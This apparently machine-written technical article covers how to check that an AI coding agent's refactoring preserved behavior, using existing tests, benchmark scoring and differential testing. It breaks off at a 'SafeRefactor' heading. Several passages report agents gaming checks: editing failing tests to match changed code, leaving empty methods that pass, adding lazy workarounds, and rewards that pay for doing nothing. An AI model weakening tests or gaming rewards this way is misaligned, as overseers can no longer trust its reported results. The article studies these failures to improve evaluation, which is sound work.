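# Checking that an AI agent's refactoring preserved behavior when the existing tests are not enough

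## What a refactoring must preserve and how an agent is scored on it

Refactoring changes how a program is organized without changing what it does, for example by splitting a long function into several short ones or merging two near-identical blocks into one shared function. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines it as a change to a program's internals that makes the code "easier to understand and cheaper to modify" while keeping its observable behavior the same. Fowler also reserves the word for work done in small steps, each of which is unlikely to go wrong and leaves the system working.

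Coding agents, language models that can edit a project's files and run commands on them, now take on much larger refactorings. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) describes a shift from local edits in a code editor to campaigns across a whole repository, the folder that holds a project's code. For *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) collected 100 refactorings from open-source projects, in which human developers changed an average of 91.5 files and about 2,600 lines per refactoring. Nobody can closely read every attempt by every agent at edits of that size, so a program has to check them.

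The check has to cover observable behavior, meaning whatever a caller or user of the code can detect, such as return values, errors, printed output and files written. The boundary is imprecise. The opening chapter of Michael Feathers's *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, hosted by Cisco Press, rules out functional changes but accepts that restructuring can alter performance. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* notes that, strictly speaking, even renaming a variable can change what some programs do.

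### An example from JMeter

Apache JMeter is an open-source Java program for load-testing servers. It keeps a set of named variables for each thread of a test run, and the method `get` looks up a variable by name. Rachatasumrit and Kim show the following edit from JMeter's history in *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Refactoring on Regression Testing*.

```java
// original version
public String get(String key) {
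    return (String) variables.get(key);
}

// refactored version
public String get(String key) {
    String val = (String) variables.get(key);
    if (val == null) {
        return "";
    }
    return val;
}
```

RefFinder, a tool that infers which refactorings took place between two versions of a program, classed this edit as "introduce explaining variable". In that refactoring, a programmer stores the result of an expression in a temporary variable whose name explains its purpose. The new variable `val` fits that description, but the three lines after it are not part of the refactoring. When no value was stored under the key, the original version returned `null`, Java's marker for "no object", but the refactored version returns an empty string.

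RefFinder's rule for this refactoring checks for similar method bodies and a new local variable of the right type, but does not check what the method returns for a missing key. Rachatasumrit and Kim reviewed the tool's output by hand and knowingly kept edits that mix refactoring with behavior changes, reasoning that developers rarely refactor without also changing some behavior. That choice is defensible in a study of how developers work, but an agent told to refactor and do nothing else would have failed the task by making this edit. Any key with no stored value is a counterexample, meaning an input on which the original and refactored versions behave differently.

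The difference is small, but a caller that tests the result for `null` will take another branch after the edit. The original version also matches JMeter's current documentation. According to Apache JMeter's *Class JMeterVariables*, `get` returns `null` for a variable that does not exist. Users can also see the difference between a missing variable and an empty one. According to the manual, Apache JMeter's *Functions and Variables*, JMeter leaves a reference to an undefined variable unchanged, so `${UNDEF}` stays in the text. When the variable-lookup function in Apache JMeter's *Package org.apache.jmeter.functions* finds no variable, it returns a default value or, if there is none, the variable's own name.

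Now suppose the repository had contained this test, written here for illustration:

```java
@Test
public void returnsStoredValue() {
    JMeterVariables vars = new JMeterVariables();
    vars.put("host", "example.org");
    assertEquals("example.org", vars.get("host"));
}
```

A test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected result. The test in this example looks up a key that exists, so it passes on both versions of the code.

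Its coverage, the share of code that runs when the tests run, is nevertheless high. The test runs all of the original `get` and three of the four statements in the refactored one. Adding a call to `vars.get("missing")` without checking the result would bring the refactored method to full coverage, and the test would still pass. *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation* (2026) makes the general point that line and branch coverage measure how much code runs, not whether a test validates a particular change. Many projects don't even have high coverage. In the three Java projects that Rachatasumrit and Kim studied, existing tests reached only 22% of refactored methods and fields.

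The remaining component is the oracle, which is whatever decides if an observed behavior is correct. In the test above, the oracle is the string `"example.org"`, which the test's author wrote. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) separates who proposes an input from what determines the expected output. For instance, a language model can invent the inputs while an existing implementation supplies the expected outputs. This arrangement suits refactoring unusually well because the original version is always available and whatever it does counts as correct. It works less well for a bug fix, because the original version gives the wrong output on the inputs that trigger the bug.

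### Every test green before the agent starts

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A scoring program gives each rollout a number, the reward, and training makes the behavior behind high rewards more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe for bug fixing as a set of hidden tests and an all-or-nothing reward. If a task has *m* tests, and *o*ₜ is 1 when test *t* passes and 0 when it fails, the reward is the product *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₘ, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

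Such a test set contains two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and should still pass afterward, to show that the agent broke nothing they check. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a benchmark of bug fixes, excludes any candidate task without at least one fail-to-pass test.

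A refactoring of working code will usually fail that entry requirement, because every test already passes before the refactoring starts. *SmellBench* (2026) makes passing tests a condition of its tasks, since a refactoring task needs code that is badly organized but works. An agent first plants design flaws in sound code, and the flawed version must then pass the unit tests that cover it. *SmellBench* sends failing versions back for correction and drops the case if the tests fail again.

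When every *o*ₜ equals 1 at the start, the product is already 1, so an agent that returns the repository unchanged gets the maximum reward. Any edit can only maintain or lower that reward. Existing tests can therefore show damage, but they can't show that the refactoring took place.

Xu and colleagues report a milder version of this pressure in bug fixing, where some training schemes reward the share of tests passed instead of requiring all of them to pass. If 95 of 100 tests pass at the start, doing nothing earns 0.95, while an edit that repairs three failing tests and breaks four others earns 0.94. Xu and colleagues argue that this reward discourages agents from making changes, because pass-to-pass tests heavily outnumber the rest in most tasks. In their experiments, the performance of a model trained on the raw share collapsed. The problem is worse for a refactoring reward built from existing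 tests alone, because it has no term for progress.

Real repositories often contain tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the refactoring, or that pass on one run and fail on the next. CodeTaste, by Thillen and colleagues, accepted a repository if at least 30% of its tests passed. It ran each test suite five times on the original code and five times on the human developer's refactored version. The agent's code then had to pass at least as many tests as the lowest count from those runs, and fail no more than the highest. An agent can therefore succeed with some tests failing, as long as the results are no worse than before. Because the limits are counts, a newly broken test can go unnoticed if the limits leave room for it or if another test happens to start passing.

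The other correction concerns tasks that prescribe a new interface, meaning the functions and parameters that other code may call. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) specifies one in 64% of its 70 refactoring tasks and runs the project's own tests plus hidden tests written for each task. A test that calls a function missing from the original code fails before the refactoring, so these tasks again have something like a fail-to-pass test. Passing it shows that the new function exists and works on the tested inputs, but the old duplicates may still be in the repository.

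Benchmarks therefore score structure separately, in one of two ways. SWE Atlas gives a judge model a checklist of yes-or-no items, such as whether the agent removed obsolete definitions, with an average of 17.4 items per refactoring task. Raghavendra and colleagues compared eight models on a common setup. Each would have passed 60–80% of the refactoring tasks on tests alone, but they passed between 10% and 39% with the checklist added. CodeTaste instead uses static rules, patterns that a program searches for in the code without running it. Some patterns should appear after the refactoring and others should disappear. The final score is the share of rules satisfied, or zero if the tests show a regression. An unchanged submission also scores zero because it satisfies none of the rules.

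Agents tend to make minor changes when nobody scores the structure of the code. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) found that agents given only a general request to improve maintainability used 41–57% of their refactoring operations to rename variables. Those edits usually preserved behavior, but fewer than half of the runs improved the study's measure of code quality.

However, a good structural score is not evidence that the refactoring preserved behavior. With detailed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of CodeTaste's rules, but only 43% of its submissions passed the tests. Behavior therefore has to be scored separately, and both benchmarks use tests to do this.

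### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

A check on behavior can wrongly accept a refactoring that changed behavior, as the illustrative test does with the JMeter edit, or wrongly reject one that preserved it. Wrong acceptances are common enough to distort results. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) found that 21.65% of the behavior-changing refactorings it identified had passed all the existing tests.

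A wrong rejection fails a refactoring that changed nothing a user could detect. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) identifies one cause as overly narrow tests, which require particular implementation details and so reject functionally correct solutions. Refactoring is especially prone to this problem because the agent has to change implementation details. For example, if a test calls an internal helper function by name and the agent merges that helper into another, the test fails even though every outside caller gets the same results as before.

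In an evaluation, an agent's score is too high if the check accepts refactorings that changed behavior, and too low if it rejects refactorings that preserved it. In training, wrong acceptances also reward careless edits, and wrong rejections teach the agent to leave code alone. Neither error rate means much without the other, since a check that rejects everything never makes a wrong acceptance.

### Why every practical check is partial

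No program can correctly determine, for every pair of code versions, whether the two behave the same. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Behaving the same as a given original version is one such property.

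No procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent for every pair of programs, because it would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable. Suppose the original version takes a number *n* and returns *n* × *n*, and the refactored version first runs an unrelated program A, discards its output, and then returns *n* × *n*. The two versions return the same result for every *n* if A finishes, but the refactored version never returns anything if A runs forever. Deciding whether they are equivalent therefore requires deciding whether A finishes.

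The theorem shows that no method can work for every program, but proofs are still possible for particular pairs of programs, for code in a restricted form, or for a limited range of inputs. Finding a difference is also much easier than ruling one out. In the JMeter case, one call to `get` with a missing key shows that behavior changed, whereas a thousand calls with existing keys would reveal nothing about missing ones. Liang and colleagues likewise note that a discrepancy refutes equivalence, while a finite run without one is weaker evidence.

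Any practical check will therefore be inconclusive for some refactorings, and whoever designs the reward has to decide how to score them. Counting them as passes rewards some edits that changed behavior, while requiring a proof denies the reward to sound refactorings that the prover could not handle.

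## Existing tests as the check: the case for them and what they miss

Most evaluators start with a project's existing tests because the project supplies both the tests and the command that runs them, so nobody has to write a specification or build a tool. Running the tests also costs little compared with the attempt they grade. Thillen and colleagues ran an average of about 1,640 tests per CodeTaste task and allowed each suite 15 minutes, while one attempt by GPT-5.2 at a task with detailed instructions cost an average of $5.17.

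Existing tests give the same result on every run, apart from the occasional unstable test. A failed test also has a name, an input and an expected value that anyone can look up. Grading by a language model needs more care, and Raghavendra and colleagues advise anyone who reports SWE Atlas scores to keep the judge model's version fixed. The same pass-or-fail rule works in any programming language that has a test runner. CodeTaste covers six languages and *SWE-Bench ProMax* covers seven.

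Existing tests also indicate which behaviors matter. Many of a program's behaviors are accidental, such as the order in which a function returns its results or the exact wording of an error message. A tool that compares two versions will report differences in these too, and someone then has to decide which ones matter. With a test, a maintainer made that decision in advance by writing it, and later maintainers kept it when they could have deleted it. On this view, a refactoring that passes the tests has preserved every behavior the maintainers chose to specify.

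Existing tests also catch a lot. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, by Simantika Dristi and Matthew Dwyer, the tests caught 731 of the 933 behavior-changing refactorings, missing about a fifth. When Thillen and colleagues gave five agents detailed instructions, 24% to 70% of submissions failed the tests, depending on the agent. According to *SWE-Bench ProMax*, large refactorings fail mainly because the agent changes the central code correctly but misses some of the places that depend on it. Tests are good at catching this mistake because a caller that still uses the old interface tends to crash when a test runs it.

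The relevance argument is weaker for untested behavior, because although a test is evidence that someone wanted to protect a behavior, a missing test is poor evidence that nobody did. In the three Java projects that Rachatasumrit and Kim studied, the tests reached only 28% of all methods and fields. The maintainers probably never got around to testing the other 72%, since it is hard to believe they considered it dispensable.

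### How four benchmarks use the tests

CodeTaste has a weak test requirement for including a task. At least 30% of the tests must pass, and a suite can have as few as 10, so three passing tests would be enough, although most tasks have far more. No test has to run the code that the developers refactored.

For *SWE-Refactor*, Xu, Yang and Chen (2026) collected 1,099 method-level refactorings from 18 Java projects, such as extracting part of a long method or moving a method to another class. They then measured test coverage and dropped every commit whose refactored code no test ran. A model succeeds on a task if its code compiles, the project's full test suite passes, and a program called RefactoringMiner finds the requested refactoring. RefactoringMiner compares the syntax trees (the grammatical structure) of the two versions of the code and applies rules to recognize each kind of refactoring.

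The model DeepSeek-V3 produced 554 refactorings that compiled and passed the tests, but only 457 of them contained the requested refactoring. Xu and colleagues examined failures from a SWE-Refactor run in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, and found empty methods that had compiled and passed the tests. An empty method can pass because the agent left the old code in place beside it, or because no test depended on what the missing body did, and the test result is the same either way.

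SWE Atlas compares the results of existing tests one by one. A submission fails if any relevant test goes from passing to failing, so a new failure can't be offset by a new pass, as it can in CodeTaste's totals. The tasks average 18 tests each. Raghavendra and colleagues also check that the agent has not modified any test file.

*SWE-Bench ProMax* has no separate score for structure, so it relies on tests to check both that the agent preserved behavior and that it did the refactoring. The benchmark uses commits since January 2025 in which developers changed code and tests together. It runs the updated suites, so these are not quite existing tests. Experts also reviewed the suites and removed tests that were too narrow, along with tests that were too broad because they checked behavior the task description doesn't mention. The full selection process kept only 170 of 29,782 candidate commits.

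*SWE-Bench ProMax* cites an OpenAI audit as the reason for so much care. The audit found flawed tests in nearly 60% of the unsolved tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of bug fixes. Narrow tests affected 35.5% of those tasks and broad tests 18.8%. Deleting a narrow test prevents wrong rejections, but it may leave some of the code with no test that runs it.

| Benchmark | Refactoring tasks | Tests that decide | Separate check on structure |
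|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTaste | 100 | The repository's suite, compared by totals of passes and failures | Static rules, about 81 per task |
| SWE Atlas | 70 | Existing tests compared one by one, plus hidden tests | Checklist graded by a judge model |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 170 | The suite as the human developers updated it, after expert review | None |
| SWE-Refactor | 1,099 | The project's full suite | RefactoringMiner |

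Test pass rates are hard to interpret alone because they also depend on how much an agent tries to change. CodeTaste presents its tasks in two forms, one with detailed instructions and one that names only an area to improve. All five agents passed the tests more often with the vaguer form, but did little of the refactoring that the human developers had chosen. GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 76% to 87% while its average edit shrank from 1,978 lines to 632. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose from 43% to 66% while its average edit shrank from 1,522 lines to 929.

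### What has to happen for a test to fail

A test exposes a change in behavior only if it runs the changed code on an input for which the original and refactored versions behave differently. The difference must also reach a value that the test compares with an expected result, and that expected result must still be the one the original code produced. If any of these conditions isn't met, the test can pass even though the behavior changed.

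In the JMeter edit, `get` began to return an empty string instead of `null`. To catch this change, a test would have to look up a missing key and compare the result with `null`, and that comparison would still have to be in the test after the agent finished.

In JMeter, Rachatasumrit and Kim traced a test named `testNestedExample1` through a chain of calls to the edited method, `get`. The test failed on the new version before it called `get`, because another method had put the wrong kind of object into a list. An evaluator who saw only the coverage data and the failure would have wrongly concluded that the tests had caught the edit to `get`.

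Across all three projects, Rachatasumrit and Kim found that 39 of the 80 newly failing tests ran refactored code. They note that the refactoring may not have caused those failures, since most releases also contained ordinary functional changes.

### Code that no test runs

Rachatasumrit and Kim compared successive releases of JMeter, the build tool Ant and an XML security library to measure how much of the refactored code the tests reached. They used RefFinder and a second tool that traced which methods and fields each test used. Overall, the tests reached 160 of the 738 refactored methods and fields, or 22%.

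Coverage differed widely between projects. Adding up the figures for each release shows that the tests reached 37 of 60 refactored methods and fields in the XML library (62%), 65 of 326 in Ant (20%) and 58 of 352 in JMeter (16%). Between two of the JMeter releases, they reached only 1 of 33. Coverage also varied by type of refactoring, and was below 10% for replacing a literal number with a named constant and for inlining a method (moving its body into the caller and deleting the method). Rachatasumrit and Kim suggest that developers may not have written tests for these edits because the edits are relatively easy to make.

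If anything, 22% is too high. A method counts as reached even when the tests run only one of its branches, and the projects were unusual among open-source programs in having both many tests and a recorded history. But all the releases are well over a decade old, and projects may test more thoroughly today.

In *An Empirical Study on Refactoring Activity*, Hoque, Ranga and colleagues (2014) found that existing tests covered fewer than a third of the refactorings in each of three Java programs. They used RefFinder to identify refactorings between successive versions and a coverage tool to see which ones the tests ran. The tests covered 117 of 389 refactorings in the charting library JFreeChart (30%) and 188 of 670 in JMeter (28%). The text editor JEdit had no tests for its 255 refactorings.

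This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hoque and colleagues did not check the detected refactorings by hand, although earlier work had found that about a fifth of RefFinder's detections were false. Their totals also include refactorings of the test code itself, 85 in JFreeChart and 70 in JMeter, and test code runs whenever the tests do. If all of those refactorings counted as covered, coverage of the remaining code would be only 11% in JFreeChart and 20% in JMeter. The two studies are also not fully independent, since both used RefFinder and included JMeter.

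*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) gives more recent figures, for code that agents wrote. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues took pull requests (proposed changes) that five coding agents had written and project maintainers had accepted. They removed any changes the agents had made to tests, then ran each project's suite to see which of the agents' new lines it reached. This worked for 213 pull requests in Java and 1,664 in Python.

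Existing tests ran 61.5% of the new executable lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the new lines. For those changes, a passing test suite showed that the rest of the program still worked but gave no information about the new code.

Most of these pull requests added features or fixed bugs, and new features contain code that old tests cannot reach. Existing tests should cover more of the new code in a refactoring, because they were written for behavior that is supposed to stay the same. The one relevant subset, 44 Python pull requests that were labeled as refactoring and also changed tests, gives some support for this. Existing tests ran 42.9% of the new lines in that subset, compared with 24.8% for all Python pull requests that changed both code and tests. The agents' own test changes raised the refactoring figure only to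 46.6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

The sample of 44 is small and leaves out refactorings that came with no test changes. There were no comparable Java refactorings to measure. The method may also understate coverage, for example when an agent renamed a function and updated the tests to match. The restored old tests would then call a function that no longer exists, and could crash before reaching the new code.

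The gaps were largest in error handling. Across all the pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues measured, tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 new Python lines inside error-handling blocks and 86.0% of the new Java lines, though there were only 43 of those. An agent that merges two such blocks can easily change which error a caller receives, and a typical suite will not run either block.

None of this seems specific to agents. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 18,375 pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of agent involvement, all from the same 391 Java repositories. In the 95 repositories they could build, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the two groups' changes to production code. A person reviewing a pull request may notice a broken error path that the tests missed, but in a refactoring evaluation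 that is scored automatically, nobody reads the untested code.

### Results that no test checks

A test can run every line of a function and still pass when the function does nothing. Raghavendra and colleagues describe a case from the part of SWE Atlas where agents write tests instead of refactoring code. The function under test, `handle_mail_rule` in the document-management program paperless-ngx, applies a user's rules to incoming email. GPT-5.4 wrote a test in which all the messages had already been processed. The test expected the function to return 0, make no calls to the mail server and leave two messages in the mailbox.

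All three expectations were correct, but they still held when the evaluators replaced the function's entire body with `return 0`. The reference solution used situations in which the function has to act, for example by deleting messages so that a mailbox shrinks from three messages to one. A function that does nothing fails that test.

The paperless-ngx test contained three assertions, the statements in a test that compare an actual result with an expected one, so counting assertions would not have revealed the problem. The same limit applies to another finding by Milanese and colleagues, that tests in agent-supported pull requests contained an oracle more often than those in human-authored ones. A useful test needs an assertion, but the assertion helps only if a broken function would make it fail.

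Unchecked results are a particular danger in refactoring because functions often do more than return a value. They write files, update shared data and call other services. Suppose a function saves a record and returns `true`, and an agent moves the saving step into a helper function that the new code never calls. A test that checks only for `true` will still pass, and it will still fully cover the refactored function. The coverage report will show that the helper never ran, but someone has to inspect the report to notice.

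It is harder to say how common this is in ordinary projects. The coverage studies can't show it, since they record which code ran, not which results the tests checked. Mutation score, the share of small deliberate faults that a test suite detects, measures it more directly. The empty methods in SWE-Refactor are suggestive, because the benchmark had already excluded refactorings that no test exercised, but Xu and colleagues give them as an example and don't count them.

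### Inputs that no test tries

Tests that run the code and compare its output carefully still miss some behavior changes, because the two versions differ only on inputs that the tests don't include. The study by Dristi and Dwyer comes close to isolating this problem. Its programs are solutions to short programming exercises, and the tests are meant to grade such solutions by comparing their output with the right answer. If a refactoring that changes behavior passes these tests, it is probably because none of the test inputs revealed the change.

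The study used Python exercises from HumanEval and MBPP, whose solutions are single functions, and from APPS, whose solutions are complete programs. Dristi and Dwyer took all 164 problems from HumanEval and sampled 100 from each of the others. They asked six models to rewrite each reference solution twice, once to make it simpler and once to make it faster, and told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. This produced 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer removed those that failed to compile or ran out of time, which left 3,538.

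They then looked for counterexamples by fuzzing, which means automatically generating large numbers of inputs. The inputs had to suit each problem, because random data would mostly produce meaningless errors in a function that expects, for example, a sorted list and a position within it. In earlier work, GPT-4 had inferred such constraints for each problem, including argument types and the relations between arguments, and people had checked the results. A fuzzer called Atheris generated 2,000 inputs within those constraints for each single function and 1,000 for each complete program. Both versions ran on every input, and one mismatch was enough to classify the refactoring as having changed behavior.

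By this standard, 933 of the 3,538 refactorings (26%) changed behavior. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Asking only for simpler code was no safer than asking for faster code. Of the refactorings that changed behavior, 202 had passed all the tests that came with the exercise.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Refactorings analyzed | Changed behavior | Of these, passed all tests |
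|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (21.7%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |

The last column shows that APPS's tests missed just as large a share of the changes as MBPP's, although APPS has about seven times as many tests per problem. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the additional tests may be redundant, running similar paths through the program. But APPS programs are also longer and more complicated, so they have more ways to go wrong and may need more tests for the same protection, which would also fit the numbers. The comparison doesn't show that adding tests to a given program is useless, but it does show that an evaluator can't judge a suite by its size, as CodeTaste does by requiring at least 10 tests.

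The 22% figure is the share of behavior-changing refactorings that the tests accepted, not the chance that an accepted refactoring is wrong. Estimating that chance also requires the number of sound refactorings that passed. Fuzzing found no mismatch in 2,605 refactorings. If all of those passed the tests, 202 of 2,807 accepted refactorings had changed behavior, or about 7%. If some of them failed the tests, the share would be higher. In training, each of the 202 would have received the full reward.

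The study's programs and models limit how far these numbers carry over to agents working in repositories. The programs are small, all in one language, and take an input and produce an output, with no files, databases or callers elsewhere in the project. The models are much weaker than current ones, so the 26% rate of behavior changes is weak evidence about agents today. The share of changes that the tests miss depends less directly on the model's ability, but it might still shift, because a stronger model may avoid the crude errors that any test would catch, and its remaining errors could be harder to detect.

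The count of 933 is also somewhat uncertain. Two thousand inputs can miss a rare difference, so the true number may be higher. It may also be lower, because a mismatch counts even on an input that the inferred constraints allow but the exercise rules out. Human checking of the constraints reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

Missing test inputs matter in repositories too. One SWE Atlas task asked agents to restructure how k6, a load-testing tool, loads program modules. A new function was supposed to run a module on the first call and return the stored copy on later calls with the same address. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a version that ran the module again every time. Any test that called the function only once would have passed, but Raghavendra and colleagues had written a hidden test that called it twice with the same address, and Sonnet's code failed it on all three attempts.

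Here it took a sequence of two calls to expose the difference, and no single input value could have done so. Repository code often keeps state between calls, for example in a cache or an open connection. The possible inputs then include every order in which callers might use the code, and a handful of tests covers very few of them.

### Refactorings that change the tests too

Many refactorings create another gap by changing the names or parameters that tests use to call the code. The old tests then can't run until someone edits them. Arie van Deursen and Leon Moonen classified the standard refactorings according to this problem. Counsell, Swift and colleagues, in *Do developers really worry about refactoring re-test?*, applied that classification to 12,046 refactorings from three open-source Java systems.

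Of the refactorings, 32% left the interface unchanged, like the new explaining variable in JMeter. Another 7% only added to the interface, so old calls still worked. A further 46%, such as renaming a method or adding a parameter, changed the interface in a way that developers could hide by keeping a wrapper, a small function with the old name that calls the new one. The remaining 15%, such as moving a data field to another class, changed the interface in ways that a wrapper could not easily hide.

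In total, 61% of the refactorings were of types that change the existing interface. Counsell and colleagues classified each refactoring by its type and did not run any tests, so 61% is not the share that actually broke tests. For example, renaming a method that no test calls requires no change to the tests. Still, the figure is high enough that an evaluator can't treat test edits as a rare exception or as a sign of cheating.

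Editing a test can be harmless or it can destroy the check. If an agent renames `get` to `lookup` and makes the same replacement in the tests, the expected results stay as they were. An agent that had made the JMeter edit could instead do this:

```java
// existing test
assertNull(vars.get("missing"));

// test after the agent's edit
assertEquals("", vars.get("missing"));
```

If an agent edits a failing test to match its refactored code, the suite passes, but that test now checks for the new behavior instead of the original. This can happen without bad intent, because an agent can make a failing test pass by changing either the code or the test. If it believes its code is right, updating the test looks like routine maintenance.

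The evidence on how often agents weaken tests is mixed. Dipongkor and colleagues looked at Java pull requests in which the agent changed tests without increasing coverage of its own code. In those where coverage was not already complete, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. This group is small, and some deletions will have been legitimate because the tested code was gone. In a much larger comparison by Milanese and colleagues, agents looked more cautious than people. For changes of equal size within the same repository, the odds that an agent-supported pull request deleted tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times those of a human-authored one, depending on the kind of change. The odds of modifying tests were also lower.

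However, maintainers had accepted those pull requests. An agent in training has no reviewer to object to a deleted test, and it is under direct pressure to make the test suite pass. Milanese and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behavior. Such tests produce no failure for an agent to respond to.

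The simplest way to keep an agent from weakening the tests is to forbid changes to test files, as SWE Atlas does, or to restore the original files before running the suite. Comparing test totals from before and after the refactoring would not reveal that an agent had deleted a failing test and added a trivial one that passes. Comparing tests by name would reveal the deletion, but not a changed expected value in a test that kept its name.

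Frozen tests create a different problem, because they fail on sound refactorings that change an interface the tests use. An agent can avoid this by keeping wrappers for all the old names, which preserves behavior but may leave the code more cluttered than before. Thillen and colleagues saw agents do something similar on CodeTaste, where editing tests was not banned. The agents added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements, which the researchers classed as a lazy workaround.

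SWE Atlas and SWE-Bench ProMax avoid this dilemma by using tests that people have already adapted to the new structure. The task description then has to specify that structure so that the agent knows which names the tests will call. This works when a human developer has already done the refactoring and someone can derive the tests and the description from that work. If nobody has done the refactoring yet, there are no adapted tests, so the evaluator has to either freeze the old tests and reject some sound refactorings, or let the agent update them and find another way to check what it changed.

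## Running the original and refactored code side by side: differential testing

If an agent may edit the tests, the evaluator needs a standard that the agent can't change, such as the original version of the code. Differential testing runs the original and refactored versions on the same inputs and compares their behavior. Its defenders say the original already serves as a complete oracle, so the evaluator needs only inputs, which a computer can generate in bulk.

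*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used the method to test C compilers. A generator wrote random C programs, and several compilers translated each one. If one compiler's program gave a different result from the others, the engineers had a possible bug to investigate. McKeeman argued that running a random test on another compiler takes almost no time, whereas a person would need a long time to work out the right answer.

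When two compilers disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. In a refactoring, the original code is the reference, so any difference counts as an error in the refactored code. McKeeman also mentions a use close to refactoring, replacing an old compiler with a new one without upsetting existing customers. The comparison then flags every result that differs from the old compiler's, whether or not the old result was correct.

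Differential testing is also used on very large codebases. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes its use at Google, whose code runs to billions of lines, to fill the gaps left by tests written case by case.

### The procedure, applied to JMeter

The evaluator first finds entry points, which are functions or commands that exist in both versions and that outside code can call. In the JMeter example, the constructor, `put` method and `get` method of the class `JMeterVariables` have the same names and parameters before and after the edit.

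The next step is to choose the inputs. An input to a function that squares a number is just a number, but what `get` returns depends on the key and on everything stored earlier. Each input here therefore has to be a short program that creates an object, stores some variables and looks some up.

Both versions then run on each input from identical starting states. They usually need separate processes, because both define a class with the same name. Each process gets its own copy of any files and databases, and the same settings, random seed and clock. Otherwise the version that runs second might find a file the first one created, and the comparison would show a difference that the refactoring didn't cause.

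The comparison covers return values, errors and side effects, such as printed output, changed files, database rows and messages sent over a network. If the evaluator leaves one of these out, changes to it will go unnoticed. When the code returns objects, the checking program has to compare their contents, or call their public methods and compare the results, because two processes never return the very same object.

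Here is a sequence that a generator might produce for JMeter, written for illustration:

```java
JMeterVariables vars = new JMeterVariables();
vars.put("q7", "x");
vars.put("b", "42");
vars.get("q7");     // both versions: "x"
vars.get("hi!");    // original: null, refactored: ""
```

The last line exposes the change, and the three lines before it are irrelevant. A shrinking program deletes one call at a time, reruns both versions, and keeps the deletion if their behavior still differs. It stops when any further deletion would make the difference disappear. Here it would leave a counterexample that a developer could understand quickly, with only two steps: creating the object and looking up `"hi!"`.

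Shrinking matters more as inputs get bigger. McKeeman used 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and typically reduced generated programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines. One reduction could easily take 10,000 compilations, but McKeeman considered this worthwhile because it saved a person the time of reading the long version.

### Where the inputs come from

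Randoop, a test generator for Java, builds random sequences of calls. It picks a method, fills in the arguments with values that earlier sequences produced, and runs the result immediately. It drops redundant and illegal sequences and extends the rest. This is a fairly neat solution to the problem of creating objects, because once a sequence has produced a `JMeterVariables` object with two entries, later sequences can use it as an argument like any other value. But Randoop doesn't favor calls that are likely to be interesting.

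A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input runs, keeps any input that reaches new code, and makes small random changes to it to get the next inputs. Suppose a program treats the four-letter command `STOP` differently from all others. Four random bytes match it about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares one letter at a time, each correct letter runs slightly more code, so the fuzzer can keep `S`, then `ST`, and find `STOP` within a few thousand tries. For a refactoring, it makes sense to record coverage in both versions, because the agent may have added branches, such as `if (val == null)` in JMeter's refactored code, or deleted some by mistake.

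A team that runs a live service can also record real requests and replay them against both versions. These requests are usually more realistic than generated inputs, but they may contain private data, and many replay correctly only if the database is in the same state as when the request arrived. Evaluators who build tasks from open-source projects rarely have such recordings. The closest substitute is to record the calls that the project's tests and example scripts make and vary the arguments.

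Whatever the source, inputs are much harder to supply for a repository than for a single function. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refactoring in a method that prints replies from a mail server. The change only named the two-character marker printed before each reply. In the project's own code, though, the method runs only after the program has connected to a server, logged in, chosen a folder and started fetching messages.

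An evaluator can get around much of this with substitutes: a fresh copy of a small database for each run, a fake server that gives both versions the same scripted replies and logs what they send, and a clock that always shows the same time. These take work to build, and they may leave out failures that happen in real systems. If a fake mail server never drops a connection, the comparison won't exercise the code that handles dropped connections, and error handling is also where existing tests are weakest.

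### SafeRefactor

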